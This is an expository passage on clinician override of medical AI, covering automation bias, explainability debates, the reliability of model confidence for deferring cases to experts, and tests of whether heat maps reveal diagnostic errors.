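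Some clinicians object that a probability drawn from a group cannot apply to an individual. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005) reviews Meehl's arguments against this and many other objections. This one fails in practice because the doctor still has to choose. If 100 patients each have an 80% chance of pneumonia and the doctor knows nothing else about them, about 80 have it, even if the doctor disregards the figure because every patient is unique. A broken leg is a reason to depart from the group figure because it puts the patient in a different group.

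### Why an expert who has seen the output is no longer an independent check

The blood result was useful partly because the model's output could not influence it. But an expert who sees the output before giving an opinion may go along with it.

If a well-calibrated model gives each of 1,000 patients an 80% probability of pneumonia, 800 have it and 200 do not. Suppose a radiologist who reads the films without seeing the model's output diagnoses pneumonia in 90% of the patients who have it and 10% of those who don't. She agrees with the model about 740 patients, 720 of whom have pneumonia, so her agreement raises the probability from 80% to 97%.

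Suppose she now sees the model's output first, goes along with it half the time, and reads the other films as before. She agrees with the model about 870 patients, of whom 760 (87%) have pneumonia. Her agreement now raises the probability of pneumonia above the model's 80% by much less than before, though readers of her report may take it for a second opinion. She also catches only 90 of the 200 false alarms, compared with 180 when she read the films alone.

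Her disagreements are as reliable as before, but there are half as many. In these disagreements, 31% of the patients she believes to be free of pneumonia actually have it, whether or not she saw the output first. That is above the 20% threshold, so her opinion alone does not justify withholding antibiotics.

The example assumes she goes along with the model at random. She would probably go along with it more often on difficult films, where an independent opinion is most useful. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, points to studies in which faulty AI diagnoses misled clinicians and junior clinicians deferred to the model. He worries that juniors who defer will not become experts, which would eventually leave nobody able to override the system well.

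A hospital can preserve more independence by having the radiologist record her own reading before she sees the model's output. This takes longer, and the model can't direct her attention on the first look. Even then the two opinions are not fully independent, because they come from the same film and a model trained on radiologists' reports may make the same mistakes radiologists do. If radiologists tend to miss tumours behind the heart, for example, the model may have learned to miss them too.

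### Does a clinician need an explanation to override?

Many of the most accurate medical models are black boxes, meaning nobody can follow how they get from input to output. Philosophers and doctors disagree about whether a clinician can have good grounds for overriding such a model, and whether an explanation would provide them.

The philosopher Alex London argued in 2019 that hospitals should judge these models by careful testing, as they judge drugs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure how lithium stabilises mood. Plausible explanations can also do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from coming back, until trials showed they were wrong. London concludes that choosing a less accurate model because people can understand it puts patients at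 risk, and he calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice".

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam made a narrower criticism in 2021. According to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), the three accept that explanations can help people study a model's general behaviour but doubt their value for an individual patient. A doctor often cannot tell whether the explanation of a single output makes sense, and so falls back on intuition. A radiologist who thinks a shadow is harmless learns little from a heat map that highlights it, since she was already looking at it.

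This criticism applies mainly to post hoc explanations, which a separate method produces for a black-box model. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, an article about a paper by Babic and colleagues, contrasts these explanations with interpretable models, whose workings are simple enough to read. A short scoring formula that adds points for age, temperature and breathing rate is an interpretable model.

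In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) reply to London that accuracy helps patients only through what doctors do with the output, and that experts are especially likely to reject algorithms they find opaque. A less accurate model could therefore produce better care. Suppose, using invented numbers, that doctors alone are right in 85% of cases, a black box in 95% and an interpretable model in 92%. If doctors follow the black box half the time, regardless of whether it is right, they are right in 90% of cases. If they follow the interpretable model nine times in ten, they are right in about 91%. But if they learned to follow the black box in 80% of cases, they would be right in 93%, so the argument depends on how often doctors actually follow each model. London also wants trials that measure patient outcomes, as Grote acknowledges, so the argument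 damages his position less than it first appears to.

Grote's stronger objection is that drugs are a poor comparison. If a drug trial includes the right kinds of patients, doctors can often expect similar effects elsewhere, but distribution shift can make a model fail even at another hospital in the same city. Good average performance also does not show that the model is right about a particular patient. A doctor who doesn't know whether the model's predictors fit medical knowledge therefore cannot tell when to override it. Cinà and colleagues add that hospitals can have both testing and explanation, and that an explanation can expose an implausible model before anyone pays for a trial.

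The best reply from London's side is that explanations may make overrides worse. *To explain or not to explain* (2022) cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise. If that happens, doctors will follow some harmful predictions they would otherwise have overridden. A trial can check for this by comparing doctors who see the explanation with doctors who see only the output, so the case for explanation itself depends on validation. Defenders of explanation can accept such a test. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even an approximate account of a black box can make doctors and AI more accurate together and help doctors justify their decisions.

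Caruana and colleagues described a case in 2015 that both sides can cite. As in the earlier example of pneumonia patients with diabetes, models predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma, who usually went straight to intensive care. Doctors could see the favourable weight on asthma in a model that was readable. Restricting the model to tested uses, which did not include deciding who needed intensive care, would also have protected the patients if the hospital enforced the restriction.

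Researchers also disagree about whether an interpretable model performs worse than a complex one. Hatherley and colleagues cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that simple models can often match complex ones, especially on data whose inputs have clear meanings. Grote doubts that decision trees or regression formulas could replace the best image models. He prefers hybrids, which build readable parts into a neural network, but notes that researchers still have to show that hybrids reduce diagnostic errors.

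How much a doctor needs an explanation of the model's output for a single override depends on where the doctor's evidence comes from. If the model reads only the film, a list of its inputs is enough to show that it did not use this morning's blood result. Such a list is also enough in most broken-leg cases, where the doctor knows a decisive fact that the model lacks. Explanations matter more when the model received the evidence but the doctor suspects that the model ignored it. Cinà and colleagues give the example of a model that treats certain laboratory results as no problem when the clinician finds them worrying.

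Suppose the stronger blood result, with a likelihood ratio of 0.05, was in the record that the model read. If the model ignored it, the true probability is about 17% and the doctor should withhold the antibiotics. If the model took full account of it, the probability is still 80% and withholding them would be a serious mistake. A feature weight near zero suggests that the model ignored the result, but only if the weight is faithful. Running the model again without the result would be a more direct check.

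Images are harder because a heat map does not show which object in a bright patch affected the model's output. A radiologist who disagrees with the model about an image, and has no outside fact to add, must rely on how often radiologists have been right in similar disagreements.

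## Tests on past cases: does confidence show which cases need an expert?

A hospital might let a model handle the cases in which its confidence is high and send the rest to an expert. This works only if the model's confidence is lower on the cases it gets wrong. Researchers can check that by running the model on past cases whose diagnoses they already know.

To decide which cases need an expert, the hospital needs confidence that separates right answers from wrong ones. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this, because a perfectly calibrated model may attach the same confidence to every answer. Researchers measure the separation with a version of the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. At 0.5, using confidence to choose cases for an expert is no better than choosing them at random.

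### Confidence stated in words

A doctor who uses a chatbot usually sees only the confidence that the model writes out. Dolphin and Knowles (2026), in *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images*, tested this written confidence in three cheap or mid-priced models: Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o-mini. The models received photographs that people had taken of their own skin, listed up to three diagnoses and rated their confidence in each from 1 to 5. Three dermatologists had already rated the same cases on the same scale.

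On 78 of the harder cases, Gemini's first diagnosis matched the leading diagnosis of two dermatologists 29.1% of the time, about as often as a third dermatologist's did (28.6%).

The models' confidence varied little between cases, though. Across 318 cases, each model's average rating for its first diagnosis was 4.1 to 4.2, with a standard deviation of 0.5 or less. The correlation between these ratings and the dermatologists' confidence was 0.05 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.08 for Gemini and 0.18 for Claude, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Because the ratings were so close together, referring every case rated below 4 would send the dermatologists very few cases, while referring every case rated below 5 would probably send them most.

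Dolphin and Knowles conclude that nobody should use these ratings to decide which cases to refer. They are probably right, but their evidence is indirect, because the cases dermatologists find hard aren't always the ones the model gets wrong. When they compared ratings with correctness directly, diagnoses with higher ratings did match a dermatologist's more often. At the top rating, the match rate was 67% for Gemini and 47% for GPT-4o-mini. But this comparison pools each model's first, second and third guesses, so part of the trend may arise only because first guesses match more often than third ones.

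Stated confidence also falls in a narrow range on other tasks. In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports* (2026), language models searched scan reports for mistakes, and more than 99% of their confidence ratings were 4 or 5.

Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis (2026), in *Confident but Unreliable*, asked six small open models basic questions, such as whether a tumour was visible and on which side, about 4,102 images, nearly all of them brain MRI slices. Depending on the model, between 33% and 46% of all answers were wrong but had a stated confidence of at least 80%. Gemma-4-12B, the most accurate model, had a total error rate of 33%, and almost all of its errors were at or above that confidence level. Qwen2.5-VL-3B had the lowest share of errors at that level, about 73%. By these figures, referring every answer with confidence below 80% to an expert would have caught about a quarter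 of Qwen's errors and almost none of Gemma's.

These conditions were hard because the models saw a single slice, while a radiologist would scroll through the whole scan. Models also have trouble declining to answer. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues included 70 images that were ordinary photographs or random noise rather than brain scans, and the models appropriately declined to answer on 37% to 75% of them. RadLE 2.0, a radiology test from Ashoka University in India, also measures whether a model can flag a case as beyond its ability. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, many models gave wrong findings with full confidence.

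Large commercial models do better on written exam questions. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties. The models got 85% to 91% right. Expected calibration error ranged from 0.06 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 0.127 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 ranked second for accuracy but fifth for calibration because it was overconfident. Calibration varied more by subject than by model, with an average calibration error of 0.041 on skin questions and 0.141 on social and preventive medicine.

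A model that states 90% confidence on every question and gets them all right has a calibration error of 0.10, yet it makes no wrong recommendations. Boie and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that a calibration error of 0.10 translates into at least one confidently wrong recommendation in ten.

Griot and colleagues came closer in 2025 to testing whether confidence shows which answers to check. They gave twelve language models a set of medical exam questions, some with no correct option and others with no knowable answer, and found that the models still answered confidently. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026), a preprint, repeats the test on 1,373 questions with two newer models. GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, had an AUROC of 0.58, not much better than chance, while GPT-5.5 reached 0.82. GPT-5.5 also identified 68% of the questions with no correct option, compared with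 19% for GPT-4.1-nano, and 56% of those with no knowable answer, compared with 26%.

An AUROC of 0.82 is an improvement on older results. *Across Generations, Sizes, and Types, Large Language Models Poorly Report Self-Confidence* covers 48 models on 300 gastroenterology questions, and the best-calibrated models, including o1-preview and GPT-4o, reached only about 0.6. Omar (2025) found that even the most accurate models stated nearly the same confidence for right and wrong answers. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the question sets differ, and GPT-5.5's average confidence was still high when its answers were wrong.

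Exam questions also supply all the relevant facts and a short list of answers. Confidence is a worse guide to accuracy with free text, at least with older models. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, the correlation between stated confidence and accuracy was never above 0.124 when models answered questions about radiology reports. About 88% of the most serious errors came with high confidence, including 62% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and 100% of Grok's.

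### Confidence computed from the model's outputs

Software can also calculate confidence without asking the model for it. An image classifier's probability is one example. When a language model answers a multiple-choice question with "C", the software can read the probability the model gave to C rather than to A, B or D. On medical exam questions, this probability usually separates right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does, but some suppliers don't reveal it. *Just how sure are you?* (Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues, 2026) also cites evidence that these probabilities become less reliable after companies train a model on people's ratings of its answers.

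When a model writes free text instead of choosing from listed answers, the probability it gives a word depends on phrasing as well as on the patient's condition. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2024) warn in *Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models* that the probability of the next word is not the probability of disease. Suppose a model gives 45% to "pneumonia" and 35% to "chest infection" as the next words of a report. Neither figure is the chance that the patient has an infected lung, and adding them makes sense only if someone has recognised that the two phrases mean much the same thing.

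Another method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases* (Han, Shin and colleagues, June 2026) tested this on 94 quiz cases with five possible answers each. Four models each answered every case 20 times and stated their confidence each time. Each option's combined score was the share of the 20 answers that chose it, multiplied by the average confidence stated for it. For example, if 12 of the 20 answers chose option A with an average confidence of 80%, A scored 0.6 × 80, or 48.

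| Model | First answers correct | AUROC, first stated confidence | AUROC, agreement over 20 answers | AUROC, combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74% | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 67% | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49% | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 44% | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

The most accurate model had the least useful stated confidence, but agreement between its answers was a good guide. For Claude, stated confidence was a slightly better guide than agreement. Han and colleagues favour the combined score, but with only 94 cases, its lead could be due to chance. For Gemini, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.73 to 0.92. The method also needs 20 answers per case, which takes about 20 times the computing.

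Agreement among a model's repeated answers can't reveal a mistake that it makes every time. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* tests models on questions that tempt a reader towards a familiar but wrong answer. On these questions, confidence calculated from repeated answers was too high in models from several companies.

### Can training improve stated confidence?

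Senoglu and colleagues retrained two small models that answer questions about medical images. They had each model answer every training question ten times, then trained it to state a confidence that matched the share it got right. They repeated this with a black square in place of the image, and with different wrong options, so that the stated confidence would fall when the model lost evidence it needed.

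The black square was worth including because three of the nine systems in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* did not use the X-ray at all and reported high confidence on wrong answers.

A model's confidence can become better at separating right answers from wrong ones even as its calibration gets worse. Retraining MedGemma-4B raised its AUROC from 0.63 to 0.93 on new questions from the collection used in training, but it also slightly raised the calibration error, from 0.146 to 0.184. A rival method had a calibration error of 0.050 on the same questions, but an AUROC of 0.69. A hospital that chose between the two on calibration would pick the one that is worse at finding errors.

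The hardest question set produced the opposite pattern. MedGemma got only about 24% of these questions right, and its confidence was far too high before retraining. Retraining cut the calibration error from 0.656 to 0.184 but left the AUROC at about chance (0.49 before, 0.51 after). The retrained model's confidence was appropriately low on these questions, but no lower on the wrong answers than on the right ones. A hospital could use this low confidence to keep the model away from this kind of question, but not to decide which of its answers to trust.

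### Passing on the uncertain cases

In deferral by confidence, the system keeps the cases where its confidence is above a cut-off and passes the rest to the expert. To choose the cut-off, researchers run the system on past cases and plot the risk-coverage curve, which shows the error rate among the kept cases against the share of cases kept.

Suppose a hospital replays 1,000 cases that both the model and an expert have read, with these invented results:

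| Model's confidence | Cases | Model's errors | Expert's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | 400 | 4 | 8 |
| 95% to 99% | 300 | 12 | 15 |
| 80% to 95% | 200 | 34 | 24 |
| Below 80% | 100 | 50 | 33 |

If the model keeps all 1,000 cases, its error rate is 10%. The rate falls to 5.6% if it keeps only the 900 with the highest confidence, 2.3% for the top 700 and 1% for the top 400. If confidence had nothing to do with correctness, the error rate would stay at about 10% however few cases the model kept.

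But the expert makes mistakes too, and the hospital cares about the total number of errors. With a cut-off of 95%, the model makes 16 errors on the 700 cases it handles and the expert makes 57 on the other 300, for a total of 73. That is fewer than the expert alone (80) or the model alone (100), and the expert reads less than a third of the cases. Raising the cut-off to 99% increases the total to 76, because it sends the expert another 300 cases on which the model was slightly more accurate.

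A high AUROC does not guarantee a curve like this. Suppose another model also makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases. Eighty of them have the lowest confidence, but the other 20 have the highest, perhaps because the model relies on a shortcut such as a chest drain. The AUROC is 0.8, about the same as GPT-5.5's on the exam questions. If the model keeps 920 cases, 20 of them are errors, or 2.2%. If a more cautious hospital lets it keep only the 400 most confident cases, the same 20 errors remain and the rate rises to 5%. Anyone choosing a cut-off therefore has to look at the errors above it, which may not show up in a single summary figure.

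*Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) shows the trade-off between the quality of AI-written radiology reports and the number kept. Before the researchers retrained the model, raising the cut-off on its confidence scale from 6 to 10 reduced the number of reports kept from 6,081 to 1,379 but barely raised their average quality, from 0.43 to 0.45. After retraining, the same change raised average quality from 0.47 to 0.64. But only 53 reports passed the stricter cut-off, so doctors would still have had to check nearly all the reports.

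Ranking cases by confidence also does not account for the decision threshold, the probability above which doctors would act. If a model gives a 4% chance of a bleed in the brain, it is 96% confident that there is none, so a system that refers cases below 95% confidence would not send this one to an expert. But if doctors order another scan when the chance is above 5%, one small fact from an expert could change what happens next. A patient with a 40% chance of a bleed would be referred, because the model is only 60% confident, but needs the scan in any case. If the aim is to use the expert's time where it could change care, the system should refer cases near the decision threshold, which may be far from 50%.

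*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) reports a large early test of using an AI's confidence to decide which cases to refer to an expert. The study ran an AI system on past mammograms from the German national screening programme. The system cleared a mammogram as normal if the score was below a low cut-off, flagged it as suspicious if the score was above a high cut-off, and referred everything in between to a radiologist.

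They tested it on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal examinations from two sites that had not supplied training data. On its own, the AI found 84.6% of the cancers and correctly cleared 91.3% of the healthy women, which was worse than the average radiologist. The combination of AI and radiologist found 2.6 percentage points more of the cancers than radiologists alone and correctly cleared 1.0 point more of the healthy women. The AI correctly cleared 63% of the examinations without a radiologist. As in the invented table, a model that is worse overall can be better on the cases where its confidence is high. Screening had found all the cancers in this test, so the replay could not count any that everybody missed.

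### Learning where the expert goes wrong

A confidence cut-off sends a case to the expert because the model is likely to be wrong, even if the expert is more likely to be. Suppose 40 of the 100 least confident cases in the table are blurred films, on which the model makes 15 errors and the expert makes 25. On the other 60, the model makes 35 errors and the expert makes 8. Leaving the blurred films with the model reduces the total from 73 errors to 63.

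Learned deferral aims to find such groups automatically. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018), in *Predict Responsibly*, trained a system on the expert's past decisions as well as the correct answers. Older methods penalized the system by a fixed amount for each case it passed to the expert. Theirs penalized it more when the expert would get the case wrong, so the system learned to avoid passing on cases the expert handles badly.

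Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, added "defer" to the model's list of possible answers. For each case the expert got right, they also added a second term to the usual training penalty, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to "defer".

Suppose that 70% of films with a certain appearance show pneumonia and 30% do not, and that the expert is right about 90% of them. The average penalty is lowest when the three probabilities are in the proportion 0.7 to 0.3 to 0.9:

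pneumonia: 0.7/1.9 ≈ 37%

no pneumonia: 0.3/1.9 ≈ 16%

defer: 0.9/1.9 ≈ 47%

"Defer" has the highest probability, so the system passes the film to the expert. If the expert were right about only 60% of these films, "defer" would get 38% and pneumonia 44%, and the system would keep the film. An ideally trained system defers exactly when the expert is more likely than the model to be right.

A system of this kind can hand cases to an expert even when an ordinary model would be confident. If the training data include enough untreated collapsed lungs that the model missed and radiologists found, the system can learn to hand over films without a drain. But it needs an expert's reading of each training case as well as the true diagnosis. Most medical collections hold only one label per case, so researchers have often had to simulate the experts. The system also learns the habits of particular experts,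 so it may hand the wrong cases to a new radiologist with different weaknesses.

Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) describe a simpler method, CoDoC, in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*. For each past case, CoDoC needs only the AI's score, the clinician's decision and the true diagnosis. It works out the ranges of scores in which clinicians did better than the AI, much as a reader could from the invented table, and refers cases in those ranges to a clinician. It doesn't use the image, so a hospital can add it to a system from any supplier.

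In a test on past UK breast screening cases, where two people read every mammogram and a further opinion settles disagreements, CoDoC cut false positives by 25% and clinicians' workload by 66% without raising the share of cancers missed. The researchers then tried it with five commercial systems that look for tuberculosis on chest X-rays. With three of them, it reduced false positives by 5% to 15% at the same rate of missed cases. The other two did not show that gain, so a hospital can't assume a deferral rule will work as well with its own supplier's model.

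The newer work on language models suggests why the gain could disappear. CoDoC distinguishes cases only by their scores. If it received the skin models' ratings, which are nearly all close to 4, it could do little more than assign every case to either the AI or the clinician, whichever is better on average. The agreement scores from Han and colleagues would be more useful, at least for Gemini and GPT-5.

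Most of the evidence for deferring cases to experts still comes from tests on past cases. In 2025, Eisemann and colleagues reported on German screening centres that used an AI system based on decision referral, but radiologists still read the mammograms that the system marked as normal. This made the programme safer for the women, but it did not test what happens when nobody reads the cases the AI is confident about.

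### What replaying past cases leaves out

A replay uses answers the expert gave when no system was sorting the cases. In the invented table, the expert made 57 errors on the 300 least confident cases, or 19%, when they were mixed with 700 easier ones. Under deferral, she would read the difficult cases one after another, knowing the system had passed each one on. She might take more care, or she might tire or call more films abnormal because so many are. If her error rate on these cases fell to 15%, the total would be 61 errors. At 25%, it would be 91, which is worse than if she read every case herself.

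Some evidence suggests that knowing an AI has deferred a case can affect how well people judge it. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2022) asked people to judge wildlife photographs that an AI had deferred. People did better when they were told about the deferral but not shown the AI's answer. Radiologists reading mammograms may not react the same way, but a replay of past cases cannot detect whether they do, because it reuses answers that people have already given.

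A cut-off chosen on past cases may not suit the next group of patients, because the same score corresponds to a different chance of disease when the disease becomes rarer or more common. The hospital would keep sending the expert cases from the same score range without noticing that the errors now fall in a different range.

The most serious gap is that deferral misses confident errors. With the 95% cut-off, 16 of the 700 cases left to the model are errors, and no expert sees them. Researchers can count these errors in past cases because they already know the diagnoses. A hospital would discover an error only when the patient came back sicker, and perhaps not even then. It would need another warning that a confident output is wrong, and Chapagai and colleagues tested whether heat maps could provide one.

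The hospital could also have an expert read a random sample of the kept cases. A 5% sample of 700 is 35 films, which would contain less than one error on average. If the model's error rate on those cases doubled, the sample would contain one or two errors, too few to distinguish from chance. A national screening programme that kept 200,000 cases a year could detect the change more easily, because a 5% sample would contain about 230 errors in a normal year and about 460 if the rate had doubled.

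## Tests on past cases: do explanations reveal the model's errors?

An odd-looking heat map could warn a radiologist that a confident answer is wrong. If the brightest patch is on the patient's shoulder, for example, the radiologist has a reason to doubt a report of pneumonia. This works only if odd-looking maps accompany wrong answers more often than right ones. To be worth using, the maps must also reveal errors that low confidence doesn't already flag.

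Chapagai and colleagues tested this on 25,554 labeled chest X-rays. They trained two networks on X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the US: DenseNet-121, the averaging network whose heat map is a rearrangement of its score, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which cuts the image into small squares and learns how they relate to each other. They then ran both on new X-rays from the NIH, Stanford Hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi.

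Each film counts as up to 12 decisions, one for each possible finding, such as a collapsed lung or an enlarged heart. This gives 303,768 decisions per network. When a network reported a finding (a flag), it was wrong 47% to 66% of the time, depending on the network and the site, so a good alarm could have caught many errors.

### Heat maps as an error alarm

To measure plausibility without showing every map to a radiologist, Chapagai and colleagues used software to outline the chest on each film and calculated an enrichment score:

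enrichment = share of the map's heat inside the chest ÷ share of the image that the chest occupies

If the chest takes up half the film and contains 80% of the map's heat, enrichment is 0.8/0.5, or 1.6. A map with its heat spread evenly over the whole film scores 1. Before the analysis, the researchers set out three hypotheses: enrichment would fall at new hospitals, wrong flags would have lower enrichment than correct ones, and adding enrichment to the model's confidence would make errors easier to detect.

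Enrichment fell for many findings with DenseNet-121 (five of six at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi), but with the transformer it rose for some and fell for others. A hospital could use such a shift to notice that something had changed, but not to tell whether the model had become less reliable.

Wrong flags usually had plausible maps. With DenseNet-121, median enrichment at each site was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and wrong flags, and fewer than 3% of flags scored below 1. A radiologist who rejected only the flags that scored below 1 would still have accepted nearly all the wrong ones.

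Confidence was a better guide. Chapagai and colleagues measured it mainly by the decision margin, which is the distance between the model's output p and the threshold t for reporting a finding, in log-odds:

margin = ln[p/(1 − p)] − ln[t/(1 − t)]

With a threshold of 20%, an output of 25% has a margin of 0.29 and an output of 60% has a margin of 1.79. The table gives the results for DenseNet-121. The AUROC here measures how well each score separates correct flags from wrong ones.

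| Site | Flags that were wrong | AUROC, margin | AUROC, enrichment | Change from adding enrichment to confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 64% | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 47% | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 57% | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |

In the last column, confidence combines the margin with a check on whether the network gives similar outputs for a film and its mirror image. Across both networks and all sites, the largest gain in detecting wrong flags from adding enrichment was 0.005, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011.

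The margin itself was only a modest guide. If the Hanoi hospitals had kept the half of DenseNet-121's flags with the largest margins, the share of wrong flags would have fallen from 57% to 42%. Keeping the half with the highest enrichment would have lowered it to 50%. At the NIH, choosing by enrichment was slightly worse than keeping every flag.

### Why the relationship reversed

In Hanoi, adding enrichment made DenseNet-121's errors harder to detect. Chapagai and colleagues had fitted their error detector on NIH patients. Among NIH flags of similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the detector gave enrichment a negative weight. In Hanoi, flags with more concentrated maps were more often correct, so the same weight pushed the detector's score in the wrong direction. The same reversal appeared with SHAP and with LIME, which hides patches of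 the image and fits a simple model to the changes in output. The reversal is therefore unlikely to be specific to Grad-CAM.

Chapagai and colleagues think much of it reflects which findings the network flagged at each hospital. In an invented example, flags for an enlarged heart always have concentrated maps, and flags for thickening of the lung's lining always have diffuse ones. At one hospital, 30 of 100 heart flags and 50 of 100 lining flags are right. At another, 70 of 100 heart flags and 30 of 100 lining flags are right. Concentrated maps therefore go with errors at the first hospital and with correct answers at the second, but they don't help a reader tell a correct heart flag from a wrong one at either hospital.

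The real data fit this account. When Chapagai and colleagues looked at one finding at one site at a time, enrichment beat chance in 3 of 20 comparisons for DenseNet-121 and in none of 23 for the transformer. The margin beat chance in 14 of the 20 DenseNet-121 comparisons and 18 of the 23 transformer comparisons.

Refitting the detector with labelled films from each site didn't reliably improve its performance on flags. It did help with findings the networks had missed, raising the AUROC at Stanford by 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for the transformer. But as Chapagai and colleagues point out, a hospital with its own labelled films would do better to use them to reset the thresholds.

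DenseNet-121 still ranked patients well at Stanford, where its average AUROC across eight findings was 0.824, compared with 0.857 at the NIH. For edema (fluid in the lungs), it was about 0.83. But with the threshold chosen at the NIH, the share of edema cases it caught fell from 42.4% to 0.8%, or one of Stanford's 121 cases. The transformer caught none. A model can rank patients well and still miss most cases if its outputs are lower at the new hospital. Dividing every prediction of the prostate-cancer model by ten would have the same effect, because the ranking would stay the same while fewer predictions reached the threshold. If the software showed a heat map only beside a flag, the Stanford radiologists would have had no edema map to check for the missed cases.

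### What enrichment cannot measure

The study is a preprint about one kind of image, and enrichment is a coarse measure of plausibility. It shows whether a map's heat is in the chest, not whether it is on the disease, so a map centred on a chest drain would score well. A radiologist might notice that the map highlights the drain, but no radiologist checked the maps for errors.

A stricter measure is whether the brightest point on the Grad-CAM map falls inside the outline a radiologist drew around the finding. On 520 findings at Stanford, it did 57.5% of the time for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for the transformer. When other radiologists each marked one point, they hit the outline 88.8% of the time. Stricter measures may not detect errors any better, though. Zain and colleagues, cited by Chapagai and colleagues, compared maps with radiologists' boxes on the Hanoi films and concluded that overlap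 is not evidence of a correct diagnosis.

*Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy*, by Abbaspour Onari, Magister and colleagues (2025), describes a network that recognises distal myopathy, a group of inherited muscle diseases. The network learned from 1,371 MRI images and reached an AUROC of 0.997. In a small study, seven radiologists then rated five of its heat maps. None agreed that the maps avoided irrelevant areas. Five said they distrusted the model, and the other two leaned towards distrust.

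Their complaints about the maps were probably fair. Abbaspour Onari and colleagues blurred each image step by step, once starting with the areas the map highlighted most and once starting with the areas it highlighted least. If a map is faithful, blurring the most highlighted areas first should lower the model's output much faster. On average, the order made almost no difference (0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1).

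It is harder to say whether the radiologists were right to distrust the model. A diagnosis can be correct even if its map is poor. But the network's near-perfect score doesn't rule out a shortcut, because it was measured on images from the same collection as the training data. Five maps are also too few to settle the question, and nobody tested whether the radiologists' ratings were lower for the images the model got wrong.

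### Auditing a model and checking one case

Researchers had doubts about saliency maps well before these studies. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random numbers and checked whether the maps changed. Some barely did, so those maps could not have depended much on what the network had learned. In 2022, Saporta and colleagues reported that saliency maps located findings on chest X-rays less accurately than radiologists did.

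Chapagai and colleagues repeated the randomization test, and their Grad-CAM maps passed. After the researchers randomized the final layer, the new maps had almost no correlation with the old ones (0.03 for DenseNet-121 and −0.13 for the transformer). A map can therefore depend on what the model learned without helping to find the model's mistakes.

Heat maps have a better record of revealing errors when someone examines many of them together. In 2021, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee examined networks meant to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays. The X-rays with and without COVID-19 came from different sources, and the networks had learned to recognise the source. Across many X-rays, the maps repeatedly highlighted features outside the lungs, such as the letters that mark left and right. This helped expose the flaw, which the networks' good results on familiar data had hidden.

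Suppose a map peaks on a corner label in 5% of films when a model ignores labels, and in 15% when it relies on them. In 400 films, an auditor would expect about 20 such peaks from the first kind of model and 60 from the second, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. A doctor looking at a single film has much less evidence. A peak on the label would triple the odds that the model relies on labels, but 85% of films from such a model would show no such peak.

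The auditor wants to know whether the model uses labels, while the doctor wants to know whether this patient has the disease. If the label marks films from the emergency department, where broken hips are common, the model may be right in 80 of the 100 cases in which it relied on the label. Rejecting all 100 would remove 20 errors but also discard 80 correct diagnoses. The developer should still fix the model, because the label will cause errors in a hospital that prints labels on every film. They can confirm the problem by covering the labels and running the films again, then retrain the model.

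*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) argues that explanations need their own certificate, because tests of a model's outputs can never be enough. Its proof compares two models that are identical except that one gives a large weight to an input that is always zero in the test data. In a hospital, the input might be a symbol that a new scanner will print on films next year. The two models give the same output on every test film, so they have the same accuracy, calibration and confidence. Once the symbol appears, the model that gives it a large weight starts to fail. In a simulation of this, accuracy fell from 82% to 41%.

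The argument holds for tests done before conditions change, but a hospital that tested both models on films from the new scanner would find the fault from the outputs alone. An ordinary heat map on the old films would not reveal it, because the symbol doesn't appear on them. To find the fault before the new films arrive, somebody has to inspect how the model would respond to inputs it hasn't yet received, which usually requires access to its weights. Shakhovska and colleagues accept that buyers of closed systems would need the supplier or an outside auditor to do this.

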